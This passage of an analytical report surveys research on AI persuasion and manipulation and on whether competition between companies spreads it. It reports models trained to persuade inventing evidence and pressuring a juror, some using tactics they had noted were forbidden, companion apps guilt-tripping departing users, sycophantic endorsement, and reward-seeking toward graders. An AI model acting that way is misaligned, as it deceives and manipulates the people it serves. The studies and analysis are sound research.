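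With a stubborn juror, who began at 0.1, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The largest possible shift was 0.9, so both models nearly reached the limit. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. The tactics that grew most were false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, and what the researchers call belief coercion, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". The smaller model used false information in nearly every trial after training against a stubborn juror, compared with 73% of trials after training against a neutral one.

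The models also invented more when the researchers gave them other tasks, such as persuading a buyer to view a house or a patient to eat better. A company that trained its assistant to persuade in one setting could find the same habits elsewhere in the product.

To find out why the reward favoured these tactics, Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 trial conversations and recorded which of 42 tactics each one used. They adjusted for the model, the prompt and the strength of the case, since a prosecutor with good evidence will persuade more easily whatever tactic it uses. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief, but some legitimate tactics, including logical argument, also had positive associations. The reward gave honest and dishonest persuasion the same credit, so the models could use whichever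 effective tactic they found most easily.

The models did not always correctly identify claims they had fabricated. When the researchers later asked whether a fabricated claim was a fact about the case, more heavily trained versions were more likely to say yes. They also made more mistakes when the question came during the trial than when it came separately. So training can increase false claims without making a model deliberately deceptive.

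Wei and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Written guidance.** Listing the acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the prompt reduced unacceptable ones by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one before training. The improvement faded once the models trained on the juror's belief alone. In some cases, a model's reasoning noted that a tactic was forbidden, and the model then used it anyway.
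- **Good examples.** The researchers first trained the models on 614 conversations without any unacceptable tactics. With examples from GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller model used 45% fewer such tactics at the start, but it also slid back during later training.
- **Penalties.** The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of unacceptable tactic in a conversation. Against the stubborn juror, three such tactics would cancel even a perfect result. Combined with written guidance, the penalty cut unacceptable tactics by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one.
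- **Better detection of fabrications.** The models learned to identify invented evidence almost perfectly, but they used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

Discouraging unacceptable tactics also limited the gains in persuasion. With guidance and the penalty, training increased the shift in the juror's belief by only about a quarter, compared with roughly 75% in the smaller model and 130% in the larger one when training on belief alone. Adding the examples from GPT-5.4-mini gave the best balance, reducing unacceptable tactics further and producing more persuasion than the penalty without those examples. A company that measured only persuasion would still have a reason to leave the penalty out.

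The same Qwen model acted as juror and flagged unacceptable tactics for penalties, so the prosecutors may have learned tactics that it failed to detect. A human juror might be less swayed than the model by an instruction to update a belief. Because all the prosecutors were Qwen models, their similar results could reflect shared origins as well as the shared reward.

### What persuades real people

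*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 language models. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how far people's opinions moved. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

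Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model made less difference. The successful methods worked mainly by getting models to make more factual claims during the conversation. When these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

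This is the strongest evidence that separate companies could arrive at the same persuasion tactic, because it comes from real people and many models. Packing in facts worked across a wide range of political issues, so companies with different users have less reason to train different habits than they would if each person responded to a different approach. A company that rewarded changes of opinion would probably discover this tactic without looking at its rivals. The loss of accuracy also resembles the result in the Old Bailey experiment, where inventing evidence was an easy way to supply more of it.

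The study does not show that an ordinary assistant will argue this way. The researchers told the models to persuade people, while developers reward most assistants for being helpful, pleasant or worth returning to. A user who wants company may prefer a compliment to a list of facts about immigration. Training for approval and training for persuasion could therefore teach models from the same company different tactics.

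### Training on many kinds of task

Large companies train their models on many kinds of task, which could make the models more likely to converge. Suppose a company divides 1,000 training updates equally among 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be rewarded in at most ten updates, while a habit that works on every kind can be rewarded in all 1,000. Training can therefore favor the general habit even if it starts out much rarer.

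*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for this kind of reasoning. It measures how much each training pressure makes a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, which means working out what will earn a high score and doing that.

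*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line.

If flattery pleases almost everybody, training should favour it at every company, even if their training differs. The effects of reward-seeking are harder to predict because they depend on who gives the reward. Two models that both learn to work out what their grader likes could behave in opposite ways, with one flattering a grader that likes praise and the other being blunt with a grader that checks for honesty.

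It is also uncertain how often training produces reward-seeking. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that teaches a model that its grader wants one thing and its users or another authority want something else, then checks whose wishes it follows. They found that versions of OpenAI's o3 with more reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One small replication isn't conclusive, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't make every model side more with its grader.

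## Shared tactics in current products and their combined effect on users

Training experiments show which habits an assistant could learn. Researchers have also run tests on commercial products to see which habits users actually encounter, including tests of how companion apps respond when someone tries to leave.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the company a last chance to keep them in the conversation. In HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), Julian De Freitas summarizes studies of how companion apps use that chance. The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the app's reply.

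PolyBuzz tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of conversations, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The study's headline figure of 37% covers only the 1,000 replies from the other five apps. With Flourish included, 31% of the 1,200 replies were manipulative.

The researchers found six tactics and tested five of them on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The companion replied with either a plain farewell or a line taken from one of the apps, and people could stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these lines and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

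| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
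| Acts out holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

The researchers report that these tactics raised activity after a goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure must refer to messages, which rose nearly 16-fold according to the averages in the table. The time people stayed rose at most about sixfold, from 16 to 98 seconds. The multiples are large partly because people who got a plain farewell wrote almost nothing. Also, the most successful line was a promise to say "one more thing", which people had to write back to hear. Across the five tactics, three-quarters of those who kept writing said again that they were leaving.

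Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long attachment. De Freitas adds that curiosity kept fewer people in the chat when they noticed an attempt to manipulate them.

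The apps used the hint in only 16% of their manipulative replies, although it produced the most messages and did not make people significantly more likely to say they would quit. If each company had separately searched for the reply that keeps people longest and annoys them least, the apps should have settled on the hint. Instead, the two most common tactics produced the least extra activity, and one of them made people much more inclined to quit. The similarity between the apps therefore looks more like a result of shared origins than of shared incentives. Lovers in fiction often protest when someone leaves, and a model playing a companion could copy them without being rewarded for it. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some of the clinginess may have come from how those characters were written.

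The case against shared incentives isn't conclusive, because the experiments did not measure whether people returned the next day, and a company may care more about that than about the last few messages. Chai also doesn't fit a simple explanation based on incentives, since its maker described selecting replies for engagement as early as 2023, but its rate was the lowest of the five. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without trying to keep them. However, it differed from the others in purpose, ownership and how it made money, and one app isn't enough to tell which of these mattered.

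### Taking the user's side

General-purpose assistants share a less obvious tendency toward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. The 11 included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, and models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models did so "49% more often". This could mean that the models' rate was 58% (49% higher than 39%) or 88% (49 percentage points higher). The researchers' chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, so they probably mean percentage points.

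The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The third dataset contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

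The rates for advice requests and harmful acts exclude answers that took no clear side, which were the majority. The typical model clearly approved or disapproved in about 885 of 3,027 advice cases and 1,432 of 6,560 harmful ones. A 47% rate for harmful acts therefore means that models openly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the harmful statements. That is still a lot of support for forgery and lying, but it is far less than half.

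Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. The endorsing model took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do.

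After the live chat, people who had talked to the endorsing model felt 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. People also rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back for similar advice. Telling them that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgment.

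This is good evidence for shared incentives. Any company that measured satisfaction or intended return visits among users like these would find that endorsement did better than criticism. But the experiments did not include a neutral assistant, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore do not show that endorsement would beat a tactful answer that explained the other person's side. People also reported only whether they intended to return, and nobody checked whether they did.

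The 11 models could share the habit of taking the user's side because of their training text as well as their rewards. The tests captured the models at a single point in time, so they could not show whether companies had adjusted their assistants in response to one another's. Such adjustment is possible but unsupported. The models are also old, and current assistants may take the user's side more or less often.

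This habit can still have a combined effect across assistants. Suppose two flatmates argue about the washing-up and each asks a different assistant who is right. If each assistant sides with its own user, the flatmates get opposite verdicts, but both become less willing to apologize. Over many such quarrels, the verdicts favor neither side overall, but people apologize less.

### Arguing with facts

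Companion apps and advice-givers influence people while serving another purpose, but in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) told models to change people's minds. They ran experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and another on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. They report that the models persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques.

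This resembles the result of the much larger UK study described earlier. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both studies, reports that each checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points of attitude change, and that a message could contain more than 20 claims. Differences in the density of claims were also the main reason some models and prompts persuaded better than others. The models therefore supplied facts at different rates, though the tactic worked for all of them.

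In their supplement, Lin and colleagues list 27 tactics, from storytelling to name-calling, and describe how two language models scored each conversation for them. They compare the scores between sets of instructions, not between models, so the comparison doesn't show whether different companies' models chose the same tactics. Changing the instructions altered the tactics considerably. When the researchers banned facts, for example, the models also asked fewer thought-provoking questions and anticipated fewer objections. Two companies could therefore get different tactics from similar models by writing different instructions.

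The instructions may also explain part of the main result. In all three election experiments, the standard prompt included an instruction to be respectful and "fact-based", so the models' reliance on facts is unsurprising. The ban on facts is a better test of whether facts mattered. In Canada, a model arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts and 2.5 points when it could not. When a model argued for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, the ban made no significant difference to voting intentions.

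Lin and colleagues compared the models' accuracy. An AI fact-checker scored the models' claims from 0 to 100, and in Canada the averages for GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models were within four points. The researchers also asked 12 other models for an opening reply to 400 of the American participants. Across these models, arguments for Donald Trump were less accurate than arguments for Kamala Harris, by about 49 points in the main estimate. The accuracy gap between arguments for the right-wing and left-wing candidates was about three points in the Canadian experiment and about six in the Polish one.

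Nobody had rewarded the 12 models for being less accurate about one candidate, so shared origins explain their common slant better than shared incentives do. A biased fact-checker could make every model appear to have the same slant. To test this, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of the fact-checker's verdicts to a balanced group of Democrats and Republicans, and the group's average rating agreed with all 80.

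These models shared the tactic of using facts, but some argued for Harris and others for Trump. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the effects could be different when people don't expect it (Nature Asia, 2025).

### How separate pushes add up

The earlier example of ten assistants rests on a general formula. Suppose people use k assistants equally often. On any given issue, each assistant pushes its users' opinions by some amount, which varies from issue to issue with variance σ², and every pair of assistants has the same correlation ρ. The average push then has a variance of:

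σ² · [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

With n independent assistants, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent sources:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Three assistants with a correlation of 0.77 count as 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent assistants. Adding more assistants with the same correlation barely raises this number, because it can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is about 1.3.

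The table applies the formula to four assistants that each push opinion with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Correlation between assistants | Effective number | Standard deviation of the average push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.58 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.00 |

The difference matters most for large swings. If the pushes follow a normal distribution, four independent assistants would move average opinion by more than 3 points on about one issue in 370, while four assistants whose pushes have a correlation of 0.8 would do so on about one issue in ten.

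Markets are rarely divided equally. If one assistant has 60% of the users and the other three share the rest, the standard deviation of the average push is 1.29 when the assistants are independent and 1.88 when their correlation is 0.8. A dominant company therefore reduces the protection that independence offers, but in this example a high correlation raises the standard deviation more than unequal market shares do.

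The formula describes only the part of the push that varies from issue to issue, so measuring the correlation alone would miss an average lean that all the assistants share. If every assistant leans one point to the left on average, the whole population moves one point to the left, however many assistants there are and however independent the rest of their behaviour is.

### Do three forecasters count as one?

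No known study has measured ρ for commercial assistants' effects on their users' opinions. The figure of 0.77 comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. A model's error is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and Gemini's correlated with theirs at about 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77.

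Because some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, but the correlation hardly changed. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

This conclusion is too strong, because errors measured against the same outcome are correlated even when the guesses are unrelated. If two people who know nothing independently pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1, on questions where half the answers are yes, their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors, and each person's random guess adds only about 0.083, so the outcome accounts for three-quarters of the total.

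The models did much better than random guessing, so 0.75 is not the right baseline for them, but neither is zero. Spiro also mentions that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from earlier research on other questions, and it would be more convincing if it had been calculated the same way for people answering these questions. Comparing the models' probabilities separately for questions that ended in yes and in no would remove the effect of the shared outcome.

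The effective number of about 1.2 still correctly describes how little averaging the three models would reduce the varying part of their errors. (Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the formula's limit for an unlimited number of models.) But some of their shared error may come from events that nobody could have predicted. The models did share one clear bias. All three overestimated the probability of a yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging them would not remove that bias.

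Spiro next looked for signs that the models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Metaculus publishes a community prediction for each question, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Between the two periods, the community's predictions moved slightly towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. They also moved towards the correct answers, as predictions usually do when more information comes in. After Spiro allowed for this, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. For every 10 points between the community's old prediction and the models' average, the community moved about 0.2 points towards the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.7.

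This is weak evidence that the models had no influence. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually good, with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model, so they had little reason to copy a chatbot. The timing also makes an effect harder to find, because Spiro compared the first community prediction after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for about two months, with the answers of models that came out later.

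In a third test, Spiro compared how much people and models overestimated the chance of a yes in each of five subjects. Before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. For technology, both overestimates were 25 percentage points. The similarity suggests that the models picked up human biases from their training text, which would be a case of shared origins. After the release, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what we would expect if people had started copying the models. But each correlation is based on only five data points, and the change was not statistically significant.

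### When a slant reaches the reader

Two studies from March 2026 found that models changed people's opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia and others read ones by GPT-4o, all factually accurate. Afterwards, they gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

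On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57. Readers of summaries deliberately given a liberal slant averaged 3.67, and readers of those given a conservative slant averaged 3.36. The default summaries therefore had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, although nobody had asked the model to persuade.

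The default effect is small, and it was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. It was also measured against Wikipedia, which may have its own slant. Influence like this could still add up across products, because people ask for historical facts without expecting an argument, and the model gives many of them the same framing.

The other study concerned autocomplete, which suggests how to continue a sentence as someone writes. Its abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their attitudes then moved towards that side. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete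 may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The size of the effect is less certain. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a brief news digest, reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, even for people who did not accept the suggested text. It also reports that most people did not notice the bias and that warning them about it made little difference. Half a point is five times the shift in the history experiment, but the researchers had deliberately biased the autocomplete, so the result shows what a slanted writing tool could do without measuring how slanted current tools are.

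These findings don't contradict Spiro's. In both experiments, the researchers showed people the model's text and soon afterwards asked their opinions on questions with no correct answer. Metaculus forecasters could ignore the models, and they knew they would eventually find out whether they were right. Most people who ask an assistant about a strike or a protest are probably more like the experiments' participants.

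Neither experiment compared models from different companies, so they can't show whether the effects would add up or cancel.

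## Whether competition spreads manipulation or holds it back

Competition between AI companies will spread manipulation if manipulative assistants attract users, and will discourage it if users leave them. In the second case, manipulation will be profitable only as long as every company does it.

### A game with two cases

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Two companies each sell an assistant. In every period, each company decides whether its assistant will be candid, telling users when their plans are bad, or manipulative, praising every plan and using guilt to keep users from leaving. The table lists the companies' profits.

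| Choices | Case A: manipulation wins users | Case B: users leave manipulative products |
|---|---|---|
| Both candid | 10 each | 7 each |
| Both manipulative | 7 each | 10 each |
| One of each | Manipulative 14, candid 4 | Candid 14, manipulative 4 |

In case A, manipulating users earns a company more whether its rival is candid (14 instead of 10) or manipulative (7 instead of 4). Competition therefore makes both assistants manipulative, and each company earns 7, although each would earn 10 if both were candid. Case B has the same numbers with candor and manipulation swapped, so candor always earns more and both companies choose it, earning 7 each. They could earn 10 each if both manipulated, because users under pressure to stay bring in more revenue when they have no candid assistant to switch to.

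Tacit collusion would raise each company's profit to 10 in either case. In case A it would mean shared restraint, and in case B it would sustain manipulation. Suppose both companies use the grim trigger described earlier, so that a company that breaks the arrangement earns 14 once instead of 10, and 7 from then on. The condition for keeping to the arrangement is then

δ ≥ (14 − 10) / (14 − 7) = 4/7

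The threshold is therefore about 0.57 in both cases. The retaliation is ordinary competition. In case B, the threat that the rival will turn candid too keeps both assistants manipulative, though users would welcome that change.

Someone who tries two manipulative assistants can't tell from their replies whether case A or case B applies, but a company would find out by making its assistant candid. In case A it would lose users and its profit would fall from 7 to 4, while in case B it would gain users and its profit would rise from 10 to 14 until its rival responded.

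Shared restraint would benefit users in case A, but companies might hesitate to discuss it. Chatbot subscribers have already sued several AI companies over an alleged pact to slow AI development.

### How much flattery do users want?

The evidence on real users doesn't fit either case neatly. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred an endorsing assistant to a critical one, as case A assumes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) examines what happens when an assistant that already flatters its users flatters them more. In the study, 1,500 people each faced ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

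In the average conversation, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. People liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only borderline significant.

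Both results make sense if users like some flattery but not too much. The same market could then be case A up to some level of flattery and case B beyond it, and competition would push every company towards the level users like best. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to that level. They sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. They found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024, which counts against an escalating race.

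A flat trend could also result from tacit restraint, but if users don't want more flattery, that alone could explain it. The experiment did not include a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so it can't show whether a franker assistant would attract users. People who want comfort after a quarrel may like more flattery than people choosing an investment.

Flattering advice did not make people more extreme, either. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people with opposite leanings made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone did. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the choices to move further apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the convergence almost disappeared. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn from the information in the advice and allow for the amount of flattery they are used to.

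Which case applies may depend on the tactic. In the companion-app experiments, hinting at something the user would miss kept people talking without making them more inclined to quit, as in case A. Pretending to hold the user back also kept people talking a little longer, but it made them much more inclined to quit, which looks like case B.

Users can respond to sycophancy without leaving an assistant. Some of the ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* stopped having conversations with it and used it only for practical tasks. A company that tracked only weekly users would still count these people and could miss the warning sign.

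Users could reward sycophancy even without liking it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised, and a user who doesn't know how reliable it is on her subject. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than other answers, the company does best by shifting some answers towards what she already believes.

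Suppose she expects a renovation to cost $20,000 and the assistant's best estimate is $35,000. If it tells her $35,000, she might go to a builder, who could expose a mistake, whereas she might accept $25,000 without checking. If she checked all answers at the same rate, the company would do best by overstating the cost instead. In this model, telling the truth is never the company's best policy, however she checks. The model has only one company, but in a market with several, users might catch more of a candid assistant's mistakes than its rivals'. That would produce case A even if nobody enjoyed flattery.

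### When rivals' biases cancel

Competition can in theory protect users even if no company sets out to. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model is built to recommend good treatments but also to favour its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are three drugs, each with a different sponsor, and each model adds 0.3 to the value of its sponsor's drug. Across the three models, every drug gains an average of 0.1, so the average still ranks the drugs correctly.

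The general condition is that some weighted combination of the companies' goals comes close to the user's own:

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here Uᵢ(a, y) is the value to company i if the user takes action a when the true situation is y, and u(a, y) is the value to the user. The weights wᵢ can't be negative, c is any constant, and ε is the largest mismatch allowed.

To prove that this helps the user, Collina and colleagues consider what would happen if one company switched to a perfectly helpful assistant. In equilibrium, no company can gain by switching. Combining this fact across all the companies, using the same weights, shows that the user already does almost as well as she would with the perfectly helpful assistant. This proof needs further assumptions about what she can learn from the assistants, but the result holds without those assumptions if she evaluates all the assistants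 and then uses only the best one.

The protection fails when every company has the same bias. If all three sponsors also wanted the doctor to keep chatting, every weighted combination of their goals would include that aim. AI companies are likely to share the goal of engagement, so this kind of competition may protect users better from assistants favoring one sponsor's product than from flattery or guilt trips. The theory also assumes that the user knows or can find out how each assistant behaves, and that the companies commit to their assistants only once, which rules out retaliation and tacit collusion.

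*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* extends the theory to providers that can treat each user differently in private. In its model, competition still forces providers to reveal what they know, because a provider that withholds information loses the user to one that doesn't.

### Could AI companies sustain tacit collusion?

A company can retaliate only if it notices that a rival has changed tactics. Conlon and Schwardmann's test suggests that outsiders can measure average sycophancy fairly easily, and an AI company could run a similar test on its rivals every week. But they mostly tested first replies from the underlying models. A test like theirs would miss tactics that depend on a user's history or target a small group of vulnerable people.

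If a rival notices a break with probability ρ, the threshold in the game becomes 4/(4 + 3ρ). The threshold is 0.57 if the rival notices every break, 0.73 if it notices half, and 0.93 if it notices one in ten. Tacit collusion is therefore more plausible for a habit that anyone with a new account would see, such as praising bad plans, than for a personalized tactic.

Slow retraining weakens the threat of retaliation, but by itself it matters less than one might expect. A company that discounts future profit by 10% a year would meet the threshold of 4/7 even if its rival took five years to respond. Few AI companies can expect the market to stay the same for that long. If the company also expected a 50% chance each year that a new competitor or technology would end the arrangement, its rival would have to respond within about eight months. Companies can act that quickly. OpenAI began rolling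 back its flattering update within three days, since restoring an old version is faster than training a new one.

The training process or the company's managers also have to learn from rivals' reactions. A rival's new tactic can affect training on users' approval only indirectly, by changing which users stay and what they approve of. Deliberate retaliation would have to come from managers, who may see usage fall without knowing why.

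The effect of retaliation also depends on how easily users switch. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 AI users in the United States in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different tasks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active users, who had used 2.83 chat platforms on average. Only 17.6% had used just one.

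Users can evidently try another assistant easily, but they may find it harder to switch permanently. Zou notes that saved conversations, preferences and files make switching harder. This can undermine tacit collusion, because a company that breaks the arrangement may keep many of the users it wins. If that company earned a profit of 9 in each later period instead of 7, the patience threshold in the game would rise from 4/7 to 4/5. If it earned 10 or more, no amount of patience would sustain the arrangement.

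Users may also be slow to discover that an assistant has become more candid. Someone who uses one assistant for code and another for recipes won't learn which gives franker advice about a business plan. In Zou's survey, 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Some of those users probably chose Claude because they already trusted it. But if trust comes mainly from use, a company that made its assistant candid in case B would gain users only gradually, and both companies could remain manipulative out of caution, even without any threat of retaliation.

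### Subscriptions, advertising and purchases

Whether a tactic is profitable can depend on how a company earns money. Suppose guilt trips drive away 10% of an assistant's users but make the others use it 30% more. A company that charges a flat subscription loses 10% of its revenue and pays for the extra use. A company whose advertising revenue is proportional to use gains 17% (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17). For this tactic, the subscription company is in case B and the advertising company is closer to case A.

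Most assistants bring in money from several sources. In Zou's survey, 32% of ChatGPT's users had a paid plan, either their own or one from an employer or school, compared with 34% of Claude's and 18% of Gemini's. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising alongside consumer subscriptions, business products and fees from developers.

Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put ads in the free and cheapest paid versions, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. The company was also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT prepares a reply, according to Schoon's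 *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026).

OpenAI runs the software that picks ChatGPT's ads separately from the system that writes its replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The benefit the article describes is that a fault in the ad service doesn't delay the reply. The separation may also make it harder for an advertiser to buy a favourable answer. But OpenAI still earns more when people talk to ChatGPT for longer, and because the ad software uses the conversation to choose ads, the company also has a reason to get people to reveal more about themselves.

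Other companies have made different choices. The advertising vendor Lapis (2026) lists Microsoft Copilot and Google's AI search features as selling ads in late October, but not the Gemini app, Claude, Perplexity or Meta AI. Google's position may be changing. Soon after ads appeared in ChatGPT, EMARKETER's *AI chatbots turn to ads as costs mount* reported that Google denied planning ads in Gemini. In December, Dosi's *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (2026) described a Google DeepMind job listing that revealed plans for ads based on users' conversations with Gemini.

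These differences make tacit collusion harder, since giving sellers different goals was one of the few changes that lowered prices in the language-model experiments. If Gemini carries ads too, the two most widely used assistants in the United States will have more similar incentives. They could then adopt the same engagement tactics without reacting to each other.

Companies respond publicly to each other's business models. After OpenAI announced its advertising plans, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The marketing agency Centric reports that Claude's daily users rose by 11% within days. This increase fits case B if users see advertising as a threat to candor, but Super Bowl commercials would probably have brought in users whatever their message. The episode does show a company trying to win users by refusing to copy its rival,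 which is the opposite of tacit collusion.

### Exploiting the same shopping agent

An assistant that earned a commission on sales would have a reason to steer people towards particular products, even in a short conversation. The nearest model outside pricing is Affonso's simulation of "vertical tacit collusion" in a related market, with a shopping platform, six sellers and an AI agent that chooses products for consumers. The agent in the simulation is the target of the manipulation, whereas an assistant that flatters or frightens its user is the persuader.

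The platform chooses how much its ranking depends on sellers' bids instead of quality, which products get a badge, and whether to place a decoy beside a product to make it look better. Each seller chooses how aggressively to tailor its product description to the agent and how much to bid for a prominent position. The platform and sellers learn separately by Q-learning over 20,000 rounds. The agent follows a fixed formula and doesn't learn. The formula adds quality, price and several biases, including a strong preference for products near the top of the list. Affonso based these biases on tests of real language models.

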